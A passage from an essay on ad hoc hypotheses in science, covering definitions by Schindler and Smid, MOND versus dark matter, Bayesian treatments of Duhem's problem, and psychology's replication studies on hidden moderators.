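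Schindler keeps the part about theoretical reasons. On his definition, a repair is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. A good reason may be a derivation or an explanation, for example, but it has to come from a theory with empirical support of its own. The astrologer's remark about the moment of conception is therefore ad hoc even though it fits astrology, because astrology lacks that support.

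His best case is from astronomy. Venus never appears more than about 47° from the Sun, and Mercury never more than about 28°. Ptolemaic astronomers accounted for this by stipulating that the centres of these planets' epicycles always lie on the line from the Earth to the Sun, which nothing else in their theory required. In Copernicus's system, Venus and Mercury have smaller orbits than the Earth, so they can't appear far from the Sun.

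Lorentz's behaviour also supports Schindler, because he was evidently looking for a theoretical reason for the contraction and not for another experiment. To make the contraction credible, he supposed that the forces between molecules change with motion through the ether, as electric forces do, which would alter a body's shape. In 1895 he admitted that there was no reason to suppose this. Twenty years later he told Einstein that the contraction would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this argument more.

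Lorentz also told Einstein that the contraction was the only possible explanation, and one could say much the same of Neptune. If the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, together with Newton's theory, gave astronomers a good reason to believe in Neptune, why didn't Lorentz have an equally good reason to believe in the contraction? Schindler's best answer is probably that Newton's theory already implied that a planet in the right place would disturb Uranus in the observed way, while nothing in the ether theory implied that moving objects shrink.

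Background knowledge can also be wrong. The Copernicans were right about the distance of the stars, but Schindler counts their reply as ad hoc because it conflicted with what astronomers then believed about the size of the universe. He also considers Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in fixed amounts ad hoc. Planck needed the assumption to account for the radiation from hot bodies, but he had no theory to explain it, and physicists took decades to find one. Schindler therefore treats being ad hoc as a fault to weigh against other considerations, and thinks scientists may use an ad hoc hypothesis when they have nothing better.

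### The bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit

Smid calls a repair ad hoc if it doesn't diagnose the problem or has no good explanation to support it, provided it is reasonable to ask for a diagnosis or explanation. He compares several ways of narrowing a theory's domain to exclude the bread that killed people in Pont-Saint-Esprit in 1951. The bread may have been contaminated with ergot, a fungus that grows on rye and other cereals.

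| "All bread nourishes, except …" | What was different about this bread? | Why did that matter? | What follows for a loaf with ergot in another village? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951 | No answer | No answer | It will nourish |
| bread containing ergot | It contained ergot | No answer | It will not nourish |
| bread containing a poison | It contained some poison | Poison harms people | Nothing, unless we know that ergot is a poison |
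| bread containing a poison, such as ergot | It contained ergot | Ergot is a poison | It will not nourish, and it will harm people |

Since every row rightly excludes the bread that killed people, Smid locates the fault of the top row in its missing answers.

The last column suggests that Popper could also explain what is wrong with the repair in the top row, since the repair that explains most also predicts most. The bread example alone therefore can't show whether Popper or Smid is right. The contraction hypothesis is better evidence for Smid, because physicists disliked it for lacking an explanation even though it had testable consequences.

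Smid's definition also works in philosophy, where there is often nothing to test. Some philosophers hold that every truth can be known. Suppose q is true and nobody knows it. Then "q is true and nobody knows q" is also a truth, so on their view somebody could know it. But anyone who knew it would know q, which would make "nobody knows q" false. Their view therefore has the absurd consequence that there are no unknown truths.

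Neil Tennant answered with a scope condition, restricting the claim to propositions that a person could know without contradiction. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig called this ad hoc because it excludes the troublesome cases without explaining what about truth makes them exceptions. The pupil who defined polyhedra as the figures that satisfy Euler's formula had done something similar. Igor Douven later defended a restriction of this kind by arguing that nobody can consistently believe the excluded propositions either. His argument also helps explain why it is absurd to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it". If Douven is right, Tennant's exclusion was sound but lacked a reason.

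Smid admits that he has no theory of when it is reasonable to demand an explanation, so his definition can't settle disputes about that. For example, some philosophers call the standard axioms of set theory ad hoc because mathematicians chose them to avoid paradoxes. Penelope Maddy thinks that axioms need no further explanation if they are simple, powerful and free of known contradictions. On Smid's definition, the two sides disagree about whether it is reasonable to demand one.

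The requirement for a good explanation also depends heavily on what "good" means. Velikovsky's diagnosis was that whole peoples had forgotten the catastrophe, and his explanation was that it had traumatised them. Smid can reply that this explanation is poor, but to show that, one would have to point out that there is no evidence for it, or that it conflicts with what psychologists know about memory. Deciding whether an explanation is good would then depend, once again, on independent evidence and background knowledge.

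The table applies the different definitions to three of the cases.

| A repair is ad hoc if … | Neptune, summer 1846 | Contraction, 1895 | Higgs mechanism, after 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody can test it independently | No | No | No |
| it has no independent support at the time | Yes | Yes | No |
| it meets all of Leplin's conditions | No | Yes | No |
| neither the theory nor background knowledge gives a good reason for it | No | Yes | Yes |
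| it lacks a diagnosis or a good explanation | No | Yes | Yes, if the unexplained masses count |

### Dark matter or a different law of gravity?

Astronomers now face a choice much like the one between Vulcan and a new law of gravity. According to Newton's theory, a star at a distance r from a galaxy's centre, far outside most of the galaxy's mass M, should orbit at a speed of √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant. The speed should therefore fall with distance, but astronomers find that it levels off. Most infer that galaxies contain a great deal of unseen "dark matter", which makes up about 85% of all matter in the standard model of cosmology.

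In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. In his theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), Newton's law holds only for accelerations well above a₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface is some 80 billion times larger. Far below a₀, the acceleration is √(a₀ × GM/r²). Milgrom thus added a scope condition to Newton's law and a rule for the cases it excludes.

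A star moving in a circle at speed v has an acceleration of v²/r. Setting this equal to Milgrom's value gives

v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r, so v⁴ = GMa₀

The distance has dropped out, so the speed stays constant as distance increases. Milgrom designed the theory to give this result, so it doesn't test the theory. But the equation also implies that a galaxy's visible mass varies with the fourth power of its rotation speed. A galaxy of 100 billion solar masses should rotate at about 200 km/s. Galaxies do follow a fourth-power law of this kind. MOND also implies that every feature in a galaxy's distribution of light has a matching feature in its rotation speeds, which is surprising if most of the mass is dark.

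Duerr and Wolf, in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, accept that MOND predicts what happens within galaxies better than the standard model does, but they judge it severely ad hoc by Schindler's definition. In its original form it violates the conservation of momentum, and it doesn't account for the bending of light by gravity. It also leaves physicists free to choose how Newton's law changes into Milgrom's around a₀.

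Physicists have tried to remove these faults by making MOND compatible with relativity. The best-known attempt, TeVeS, implied that gravitational waves and light travel at different speeds. In 2017 astronomers detected both from a collision of two neutron stars and found that the speeds agree to about one part in 10¹⁵. A newer version gives equal speeds and fits the radiation left over from the early universe, but Duerr and Wolf complain that its inventors chose its adjustable functions to get these results.

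They conclude that dark matter is also somewhat ad hoc, though less so than MOND. General relativity doesn't require matter to be visible, and several kinds of evidence besides rotation speeds point to unseen mass, including the bending of light by clusters of galaxies. But the accepted theory of particles includes no suitable particle, and attempts to detect dark matter directly had failed when they wrote.

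Merritt (2021) had already defended MOND on other grounds, arguing that it has made successful novel predictions, some very surprising to anyone who accepts the standard model. He said the standard model has rarely if ever done so since cosmologists added dark matter to it around 1980, and has mostly accommodated data after the fact.

The two sides apply different standards. Merritt gives credit for prediction, as Lakatos did, while Duerr and Wolf judge each theory by how well it fits with accepted physics. Anyone who proposes to replace an accepted law starts at a disadvantage by that second standard, as Copernicus did. Duerr and Wolf deny that the standard is biased towards dark matter. They argue that background knowledge includes beliefs about what exists as well as laws, so a new kind of matter can conflict with it too. They also take general relativity as established and do not ask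 how ad hoc it is. This is reasonable for a theory that has passed so many precise tests, although most involve accelerations far above a₀.

Duerr and Wolf say their verdict concerns a theory's plausibility, not the likelihood that it is true, so one can accept the verdict and still think Milgrom found something important. Helbig takes roughly this view in *Sonne und Mond, or, the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. He calls MOND ad hoc but still interesting, because nobody disputes the observations behind it and it is unclear whether mainstream astrophysics can explain them naturally.

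### What scientists mean by the word

Philosophers have mostly inferred what scientists think from a few historical cases. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler asked scientists directly. He surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all with a doctorate or working towards one, whom he recruited online and through heads of department. He asked them whether new phenomena that a theory correctly predicts are better evidence than known phenomena that it explains, and when it is acceptable to use ad hoc hypotheses.

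| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena are better evidence | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena are better evidence | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Never use ad hoc hypotheses | 26.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| Use them under certain circumstances | 54.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| They are nothing to worry about | 19.6% | 12.5% | 19.8% |

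Schindler also asked how one can recognise an ad hoc hypothesis, apart from its being there to save a theory. Respondents rated four features separately, so they could agree with all of them. These are the shares who agreed:

| An ad hoc hypothesis … | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no independent empirical support | 60.3% | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| has many free parameters | 54.2% | 59.3% | 51.2% |
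| is not testable | 50.9% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| doesn't cohere well with what we know | 43.5% | 40% | 39.5% |

In every group surveyed, Schindler's own answer, coherence, had the lowest average score, and fewer people agreed with it than with untestability. Schindler describes untestability as the least popular answer, and it did attract the most disagreement. The low support for coherence is only weak evidence against his account, because a hypothesis can fit with everything we know without anyone having a reason to believe it. Such a hypothesis would be ad hoc by his definition but not by the wording of the survey. He didn't offer a missing explanation as an option, so the survey provides little evidence about Smid's account.

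The sample may not be typical, since people who enjoy such questions are more likely to finish a survey about them, and 226 people left it incomplete. Even so, the answers make it hard to believe the philosopher J. Christopher Hunt's claim that "ad hoc" is purely a matter of taste. Most respondents thought that ad hoc hypotheses need some justification. Those who would never use them were especially likely to call them untestable, so some of the disagreement about whether to allow them may come from different ideas of what they are.

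Scientists who would allow ad hoc hypotheses under certain circumstances often mentioned cases where the hypothesis is testable, helps to develop a new theory, or has no available alternative. Twenty-five scientists said that an ad hoc hypothesis is acceptable only temporarily, and sixteen said that whoever uses one should admit that it is ad hoc.

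## Can probability measure the cost of a repair?

Most of the scientists in Schindler's survey would use an ad hoc hypothesis in some circumstances, so they apparently think that a repair's benefits can outweigh its cost. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, think they can calculate that cost with Bayes's rule. They multiply each hypothesis's probability before an observation, called its prior, by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach claimed in 1989 that this rule answers the questions Lakatos had left open. Mayo quotes the passage in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996).

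### How a failed prediction spreads the blame

Suppose a theory T has probability 0.8, an auxiliary hypothesis A has probability 0.5, and the two are independent. Scientists then observe something that is impossible if T and A are both true, and has probability 0.1 otherwise.

| Possibility | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
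| T true, A false | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| T false, A true | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Both false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

T falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and A from 0.5 to 0.17. Someone with these priors can rationally keep the theory and blame the auxiliary. The figure of 0.1 makes no difference, because it appears in every row that survives. If t and a are the priors of T and A, the new probability of T is

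t(1 − a) ÷ (1 − ta)

In 2001 Strevens proposed a general formula for Duhem's problem that reduces to this one when T and A are independent. Its result is different for people who trust the theory less.

| Prior of T (A starts at 0.5) | New probability of T | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

A supporter and a sceptic can therefore see the same failure, blame different assumptions and both follow the rule correctly.

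But T becomes less probable each time the supporter blames a new auxiliary. In the worked example, the first failure lowers the odds on T from 4:1 to 2:1. If a second prediction fails and the supporter blames a different auxiliary, also with a probability of 0.5, the odds halve again and the probability of T falls to 0.5. A third failure blamed on yet another such auxiliary lowers it to 0.33. If a single false auxiliary accounts for all three failures, the odds halve only once and the probability of T stays at 0.67. This favours the Neptune hypothesis, since one planet accounted for a long series of wrong predicted positions for Uranus.

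### The Moon's motion and Newton's rivals

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this method in 1979 to a problem about the Moon, which appears to have been speeding up in its orbit over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have derived the effect from Newton's theory, and astronomers considered this a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant the theory accounted for only about half of the effect. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. If the Earth's rotation slows, the days get longer and the Moon seems to speed up.

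In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) repeated the calculation with a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption about the Earth's rotation, his best guess at what a nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet. Most rivals to Newton's theory didn't predict that the Moon would speed up either, so he estimated that only about 2% of the rivals' total probability belonged to those that did. On these figures, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the rotation assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

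Strevens's formula gives 0.78 and 0.13 for the same priors, because it leaves out how well the rivals explain the result. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that his simplification is much stronger than it looks. Strevens reasonably wanted to isolate the effect of learning that T and A are not both true. But an astronomer learns more than that from observing the Moon, and with the extra information the probability of Newton's theory barely falls.

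Dorling shows that scientists should not always blame the assumption they trusted least. If the auxiliary starts with a probability of 0.99, well above the 0.9 for Newton's theory, it still falls to about 0.17, while Newton's theory falls only to 0.75.

Dorling thinks that social scientists can rarely protect a theory in this way, because a plausible rival usually predicts the awkward result. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. If we keep the priors of 0.9 and 0.99 and suppose, as Dorling does, that the rivals made rising living standards practically certain, the probability of Marx's theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.08. Dorling is generous to the rivals, since David Ricardo and other economists had also expected wages to stay near subsistence. But even if the rivals gave rising living standards only an even chance, the probability of Marx's theory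 would fall to 0.15. This is a better objection to the Marxist repairs than Lakatos's complaint about their timing.

A failed prediction can make a theory more probable. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents by checking whether an iron rod turns when it is magnetised. As Dorling tells it, the rod turned, but the measured value differed from the predicted value by a factor of two. Einstein and de Haas in fact reported the value they expected, and other experimenters found the discrepancy. Physicists could not explain the factor, but they took the experiment as strong support because, without such currents, there was no reason to expect anything close to this result.

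Suppose that the odds against an unknown disturbance were 1,000 to 1, and that the rival theories gave the result a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the result was nearly certain given both the currents and a disturbance, as Dorling assumes, the odds on the theory rise about tenfold. That assumption seems to favour the theory too much. An unknown disturbance could have changed the result by many different amounts, and if the chance of its producing this one was 1 in 10, the odds don't rise at all.

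### What an unexplained exception costs

Narrowing a theory's domain can't by itself make the theory less probable. "Water boils at 100 °C at standard pressure" follows from "water boils at 100 °C", so it is at least as probable. Popper concluded from such cases that scientists should not simply aim for probable theories. To measure how an exception affects probability, we have to compare claims that cover every case.

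Suppose someone boils water in ten kitchens. The thermometer shows 100 °C in nine of them and 92 °C in the tenth, a mountain hut. One hypothesis is that water boils at 100 °C in all ten kitchens and the odd reading is a mistake. Another is that the law holds everywhere except in the hut. Before the experiment, we might have thought that no exception and exactly one exception were equally likely. But an unexplained exception could equally have been in any of the ten kitchens, so the second hypothesis gets only a tenth of the probability we gave to there being one exception. This tenfold reduction is 3.3 bits, where each bit halves the probability.

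Now suppose that each hypothesis's forecasts are right 90% of the time. The hypothesis with the exception forecast the hut reading correctly and the plain law did not, so the reading favours the exception by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. The plain law started 10 to 1 ahead, so it still leads slightly. If someone with another thermometer also gets 92 °C in the hut, the odds shift by another factor of 9, and the exception leads by 8.1 to 1. This agrees with Popper's distinction between single and repeatable readings.

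A third hypothesis is that the law fails at high altitude. It fits the ten kitchens exactly as well as "except in this hut" does, but it also forecasts that the law will fail in other high kitchens, where the exception for the hut implies that it will hold. If we test three new high kitchens, the results bear on the two repairs like this:

| High kitchens where the law fails | What the evidence favours |
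|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | The altitude condition, by 729 to 1 |
| 2 of 3 | The altitude condition, by 9 to 1 |
| 1 of 3 | The exception for the hut, by 9 to 1 |
| 0 of 3 | The exception for the hut, by 729 to 1 |

The figure of 729 is 9 × 9 × 9, one factor of 9 for each forecast. Multiplying them assumes that the three kitchens are independent tests. If all three use the same faulty thermometer, their results provide little more evidence than one result would.

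The altitude condition also carries a penalty, because the hut may differ from the other kitchens in many ways, such as having a wood stove, a copper pot or a bearded cook. If there are forty such features and we have no idea which matters, altitude gets a fortieth of the prior, against a tenth for the hut. It therefore starts 4 to 1 behind, and after three failures it leads by about 182 to 1 instead of 729 to 1. Background knowledge can reduce the penalty, since few people would expect the cook's beard to matter. Schindler's demand for a theoretical reason can be understood here as a demand for a better prior.

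A cautious defender might exclude the hut and refuse to forecast anything about other kitchens. We can represent this by giving the law an even chance of failing in each new kitchen. Three failures would then favour the altitude condition over the cautious version by only 5.8 to 1, because the cautious version had already given each failure a probability of one half. But if the law held in all three kitchens, the cautious version would do worse than the plain exception for the hut, which predicted that the law would hold.

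### Why extra parameters make predictions worse

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a different reason to be wary of ad hoc theories, one that does not depend on anyone's priors. Measurements usually contain random error, or noise. A theory with many adjustable parameters can fit this noise along with the underlying pattern, but the noise will be different in the next set of measurements. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, a curve with ten parameters can pass exactly through ten noisy points, and it may swing wildly between them.

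Forster and Sober relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It estimates how accurately a family of curves will predict new data as

log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to the data. A useless parameter raises it by about ½ on average, by fitting noise, and makes predictions of new data worse by about the same amount. Akaike's correction subtracts 1 for each parameter to account for both effects. An extra parameter therefore has to make the data more than about 2.7 times as probable before we should expect it to improve predictions.

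A list of unexplained exceptions works much like extra parameters, since people choose each exception to fit data they have already seen. The comparison isn't exact, because Akaike's result is for quantities that can vary continuously, in large samples. We therefore can't simply apply a penalty of 1 for excluding a hut. The result also concerns new data from the same source as the old. We can use it to judge whether a curve will do well on more readings from the same ten kitchens, but people who add a scope condition often want to know what will happen somewhere else.

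Forster and Sober thought that Bayesians had trouble explaining why simpler theories are preferable. A straight line is a parabola with the curvature set to zero, so "the points lie on some straight line" can't be more probable than "the points lie on some parabola". Scope conditions raise the same difficulty. A Bayesian can avoid this by comparing straight lines only with parabolas that curve, just as the kitchen example compared no exceptions with exactly one, but must still decide how to divide the prior probability between them.

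### Who chooses the numbers?

Someone who starts with enough confidence in a theory can remain confident after almost any single failed prediction. If T has a prior of 0.999 and A a prior of 0.5, a failed prediction lowers T only to 0.998. Psychologists commonly regard such resistance to evidence as a flaw in reasoning. Gershman (2019), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that it can be rational when people have auxiliary hypotheses to blame, and gives Neptune as an example of how such hypotheses can lead to discoveries. He is right that stubbornness alone doesn't prove that someone is reasoning badly, but they are reasoning well only if they had good grounds for their initial confidence.

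Repeated failures should make even very confident people less sure of a theory. If they start with a probability of 0.999 and blame each of ten failures on a new auxiliary with a prior of 0.5, their probability for the theory should fall to about 0.49.

Defenders could avoid this by saying they never trusted the auxiliaries much, but the same doubt also reduces the credit they can take for successful predictions. Suppose a prediction is certain to succeed if T and A are both true, and otherwise has a 10% chance of succeeding.

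| Probability of A | A success multiplies the odds on T by | A failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

An astrologer who mentions the moment of conception only after a failure is using the top row for successes and the bottom row for failures. Anyone who states the probability of A before the test has to use the same row whatever the result.

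New evidence can also overcome the priors. Dorling discusses two experiments designed to decide between quantum theory and its rivals, the local hidden-variable theories, which explain correlations between distant particles by properties the particles already had. To make the case as hard as possible, he assumes that both experimenters, Richard Holt and John Clauser, lean slightly against quantum theory, giving it a probability of 0.45, and trust Holt's apparatus (0.8) more than Clauser's (0.5). Holt's result goes against quantum theory and lowers its probability to 0.14. Clauser then gets a preliminary result in its favour, with a 1% chance of being a fluke, which raises the probability to 0.89. Their confidence in Holt's apparatus falls below 10%. Clauser's result has such a large effect because an insensitive apparatus could easily miss the correlations that quantum theory predicts but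 would rarely produce them by accident.

More seriously, the calculation requires the probability of the result if the theory is false, and "false" covers theories that nobody has thought of. Dorling's 2% was meant to include unknown rivals, but he had no way of counting them. An astronomer in 1859 who applied his figures to Mercury would have kept nearly 90% confidence in Newton's theory and gone looking for Vulcan. Nobody could have foreseen general relativity from the calculation. The factor of a tenth for an exception has the same weakness. It was a tenth because there were ten kitchens, and in most real disputes nobody has listed the possible exceptions before the failure. Afterwards, the defender's preferred exception can easily look like the only one anybody would have considered.

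Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that Bayesian reconstructions don't establish which hypothesis scientists ought to blame. Her alternative, error statistics, tests auxiliary hypotheses separately from the main theory. In the Moon's case, astronomers can test the Earth's rotation by observing other bodies. If the Earth is slowing down, the Sun and the planets should seem to speed up too, and in 1939 the astronomer Harold Spencer Jones showed that they do. His result is much better evidence than a guess about how probable Victorian astronomers would have thought each hypothesis.

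Mayo also called Dorling's exercise a "homework problem", as Hartmann (2024) recalls. The suspicion is that anyone who knows which assumption scientists blamed can find priors to justify it. Dorling says that he chose his figures without trying to vindicate the astronomers, and that the conclusion survives large changes to those figures. He is right about the priors, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 2%, as the comparison with Marx shows. Hartmann doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, though Hartmann himself considers Bayesianism a progressive research programme in the methodology of science. A Bayesian can accept Spencer Jones's evidence, since it directly lowers the probability of the auxiliary. The Bayesian calculation adds a way to find out which numbers the two sides disagree about.

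People can compare the probabilities they give a theory only if they mean the same theory. Dorling remarks in a note that theories are not stated with precise domains. No nineteenth-century physicist was committed to Newton's laws at arbitrarily small distances, for example, and whether someone gives the theory a prior of 0.6 or 0.9 depends partly on how much they take it to cover. When Hermann von Helmholtz objected to Wilhelm Weber's theory of electromagnetism by imagining bodies moving faster than light, Weber replied that such speeds were physically impossible. Helmholtz and others seem to have accepted this as a fair answer. If Weber had instead excluded some speeds that experimenters could reach, his theory would have become more probable only because it covered less, and he could not have counted the increase as support from evidence.

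## Do scope conditions proposed after a failure survive testing?

Nobody could check the cases that Weber excluded, because no experimenter can make a body move faster than light. Scope conditions in social science are usually easier to test. If a finding's defenders say it holds only for American students, other researchers can repeat the study with American students. Psychologists have run many such tests since about 2015, so there is now some evidence on how often these conditions turn out to be right.

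### Stating the scope first

Sociologists had taken up the problem thirty years earlier. In *Scope Statements* (1985), Henry Walker and Bernard Cohen complained that their colleagues rarely stated the conditions under which they expected their theories to hold. Without such conditions, most sociological claims are false, because someone can find a society or a group that contradicts them. If the author leaves the limits unstated, nobody can tell whether a failure counts against the theory. Walker and Cohen wanted theorists to state their conditions before the test, in general terms that don't name particular places or periods. Failures within that scope would then count against the theory, and researchers could try to widen the scope later.

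*On Scope Conditions* (Foschi, 1997) examines how social scientists use such conditions, particularly in research on small groups. According to one well-known theory in that field, people with high status outside a group also have more influence inside it, even over matters unrelated to their status. A surgeon on a jury, for example, will tend to sway the other jurors. The theory is limited to groups whose members share a task and think they should take one another's opinions into account, so a surgeon whom everyone ignores at a party is not a counterexample.

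A defender could use such a condition to excuse a failed prediction. If the surgeon has no influence on the jury either, the defender can say that those jurors didn't feel obliged to listen to one another. Researchers therefore need a way to check the condition without looking at who had influence, much as engineers can find a spring's elastic limit without checking Hooke's law. In a laboratory, they can help to create the condition by telling participants that the whole group will get a single score. The condition is harder to establish with real juries. A theorist who stated some conditions in advance can also add another after each failure, although readers can compare the new list with the old one.

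### Hidden moderators

The Reproducibility Project, a large collaboration of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies and reported the results in 2015. According to Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*, 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large as those in the original studies.

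Some of the original authors replied that the replication had differed from their study in a way that mattered. Psychologists call a feature that changes the size of an effect a moderator, or a hidden moderator if nobody measured it.

Hidden moderators are easy to think of. In 2001 Jamie Goldenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had been thinking about death preferred an essay describing humans as unlike other animals. A later replication with Spanish participants, *Are we truly special and unique?*, did not reproduce the result. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about being unique, mind less about resembling animals, or have less fear of death. The replicators thought all of these unlikely but couldn't rule them out. Researchers could test the last suggestion by measuring fear of death in both countries. Until someone does, that suggestion carries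 the same penalty as the exception for one kitchen out of ten, since the reviewers could have named many other differences between Spain and America.

Researchers have tested one such suggestion. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, than when they hold it between their lips. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016 and found almost no difference. Strack pointed out that the replicators had filmed their participants, and that people who feel watched may pay less attention to their own feelings. In 2018 Tom Noah and colleagues ran the experiment with and without a camera and found the effect only without one. But the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence for Strack's explanation. A later collaboration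 in 19 countries found that people who deliberately smiled felt a little happier, but its evidence on the pen method was inconclusive.

The blog Replication Index raises a problem for hidden moderators in general. If small changes in the setting can abolish an effect, many original studies should have failed too, yet nearly all the published ones succeeded. Perhaps journals printed only the successes, or researchers adjusted their methods until the effect appeared. A defender of hidden moderators can accept either explanation, and the adjustments may even have found the right conditions. But in that case the researchers left out of their papers the failures that could have shown where the effect stops.

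### Do context-sensitive findings fail more often?

Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016) looked at all 100 studies together in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*. Three raters judged how much each result was likely to depend on its setting. As an example, quoted in NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything*, Van Bavel said he would expect African Americans to react differently to an advertisement for a "color-blind work environment" in 1960s Alabama than in 2000s Atlanta. How people perceive abstract shapes should vary much less. Studies rated more sensitive to context replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in success.

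In *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar traced the correlation to a difference between two branches of the field. Replications succeeded for 53% of the studies in cognitive psychology and 28% of those in social and personality psychology, which the raters had judged far more sensitive to context. Within each branch the correlation nearly vanished, to −0.04 for cognitive psychology and −0.08 for social and personality psychology.

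Van Bavel answered that one can't control for the branch of psychology because it is "part of the construct of interest" (Psych Brief, 2016, *The replication crisis, context sensitivity, and the Simpson's (Paradox)*). He has a point. If social psychology replicates badly because its findings depend on context, comparing studies only within branches removes much of the effect he was looking for. But one would then expect the most context-sensitive social psychology studies to do clearly worse than the least sensitive ones, and they did hardly any worse. Still, Inbar's analysis can't rule out a moderate relationship, because it included so few studies. His figures imply that a higher context-sensitivity rating multiplies the odds of replication by anything from about 0.5 to 1.4.

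Another critic, Berger, objected that "context sensitivity" is too vague to be useful, because a setting can affect a result in countless ways. He wanted researchers to specify in advance which feature of the setting would change the result, and in which direction.

### The same studies in many places

If a hidden moderator explains a failed replication, the effect should appear in some settings and not in others. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, running each study in about half the samples. Fifteen of the 28 replications produced a significant effect in the original direction. The median difference between two group averages was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

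The effects varied less between samples than one would expect if hidden moderators explained the failed replications. Eleven of the 28 effects varied significantly, but most of those were among the largest overall. Only one effect with an average near zero varied significantly. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between people from rich Western democracies and people from elsewhere.

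In most of the findings that varied noticeably, the true effect had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 between samples. If a finding had an average effect of zero and varied by that much, following a bell curve, the effect would reach 0.2, which psychologists call small, in about one setting in forty, and would reach 0.6 practically nowhere.

However, such a study can reveal a moderator only if the moderator varies across the samples. Participants everywhere did the same tasks at roughly the same time, so a fault in the materials, or a change in society since the original study, could have weakened an effect in every sample.

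### Giving the experts what they asked for

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether faulty designs explained failed replications in the Reproducibility Project. In 11 of the project's 100 replications, the original authors had objected to the design before data collection, and only one of the 11 succeeded. Critics of the project later cited such objections as a likely reason for its failures. These objections are more credible than most excuses because the original authors made them before they knew the result.

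Ebersole and colleagues repeated ten of the eleven studies. They revised each design to meet the objections and sent it to expert reviewers, including original authors who were willing to take part. Then they ran the old and revised designs with 13,955 participants in total. The table shows six of the ten, with effects expressed as correlations.

| Subject of the study | Main changes in the revised design | Original | Old design | Revised design |
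|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tempting fate makes a bad outcome seem likelier | Students at elite universities instead of online workers | .19 | −.04 | −.01 |
| Reconciliation between victims and wrongdoers | A story that students could relate to more easily | .27 | .02 | .09 |
| Anger in bargaining | No one who had studied psychology or economics; participants could not see or hear one another | .38 | .06 | .23 |
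| Measures of racial attitudes | American participants and English materials instead of Italian ones | .35 | .05 | −.16 |
| How fast people spot snakes | Frogs instead of caterpillars for comparison; only three-year-olds and their parents | .48 | .01 | .04 |
| Whether doubts about free will lead to cheating | A different task to weaken belief in free will | .50 | .04 | .05 |

Across all ten studies, the median correlation was .37 for the originals, .04 for the old designs and .05 for the revised ones. The revisions raised the correlation by an average of .002 or .014, depending on the method of analysis. The upper limits of the 95% intervals were .04 and .05, and even an increase that large would leave most of the gap between the original and old-design results unexplained.

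Two of the ten revised designs produced a significant effect, and none of the old ones did. If the original findings had been accurate, about nine of the revised designs should have produced one. Only the reconciliation study had both a significant effect and a significant improvement over the old design (p = .012), and its effect was still two-thirds smaller than the original. Even if none of the revisions made any difference, there would be about an 11% chance of getting a p-value this low in at least one of ten comparisons. The bargaining study may also have improved, but only 119 people took part in the revised version, and its result is compatible with both no effect and the original effect of .38.

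Ebersole and colleagues also asked other psychologists to bet on the results. The 31 who bet expected about three successes in ten under either design, and their bets were almost unrelated to which studies succeeded.

Another common explanation for failed replications is that the replicators lacked skill. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, examined 100 scientists' attempts to replicate five studies. They found no relationship between the results and each scientist's h-index, a measure of how often others cite their work. This is only weak evidence about skill, since a much-cited professor may be poor at running a particular experiment.

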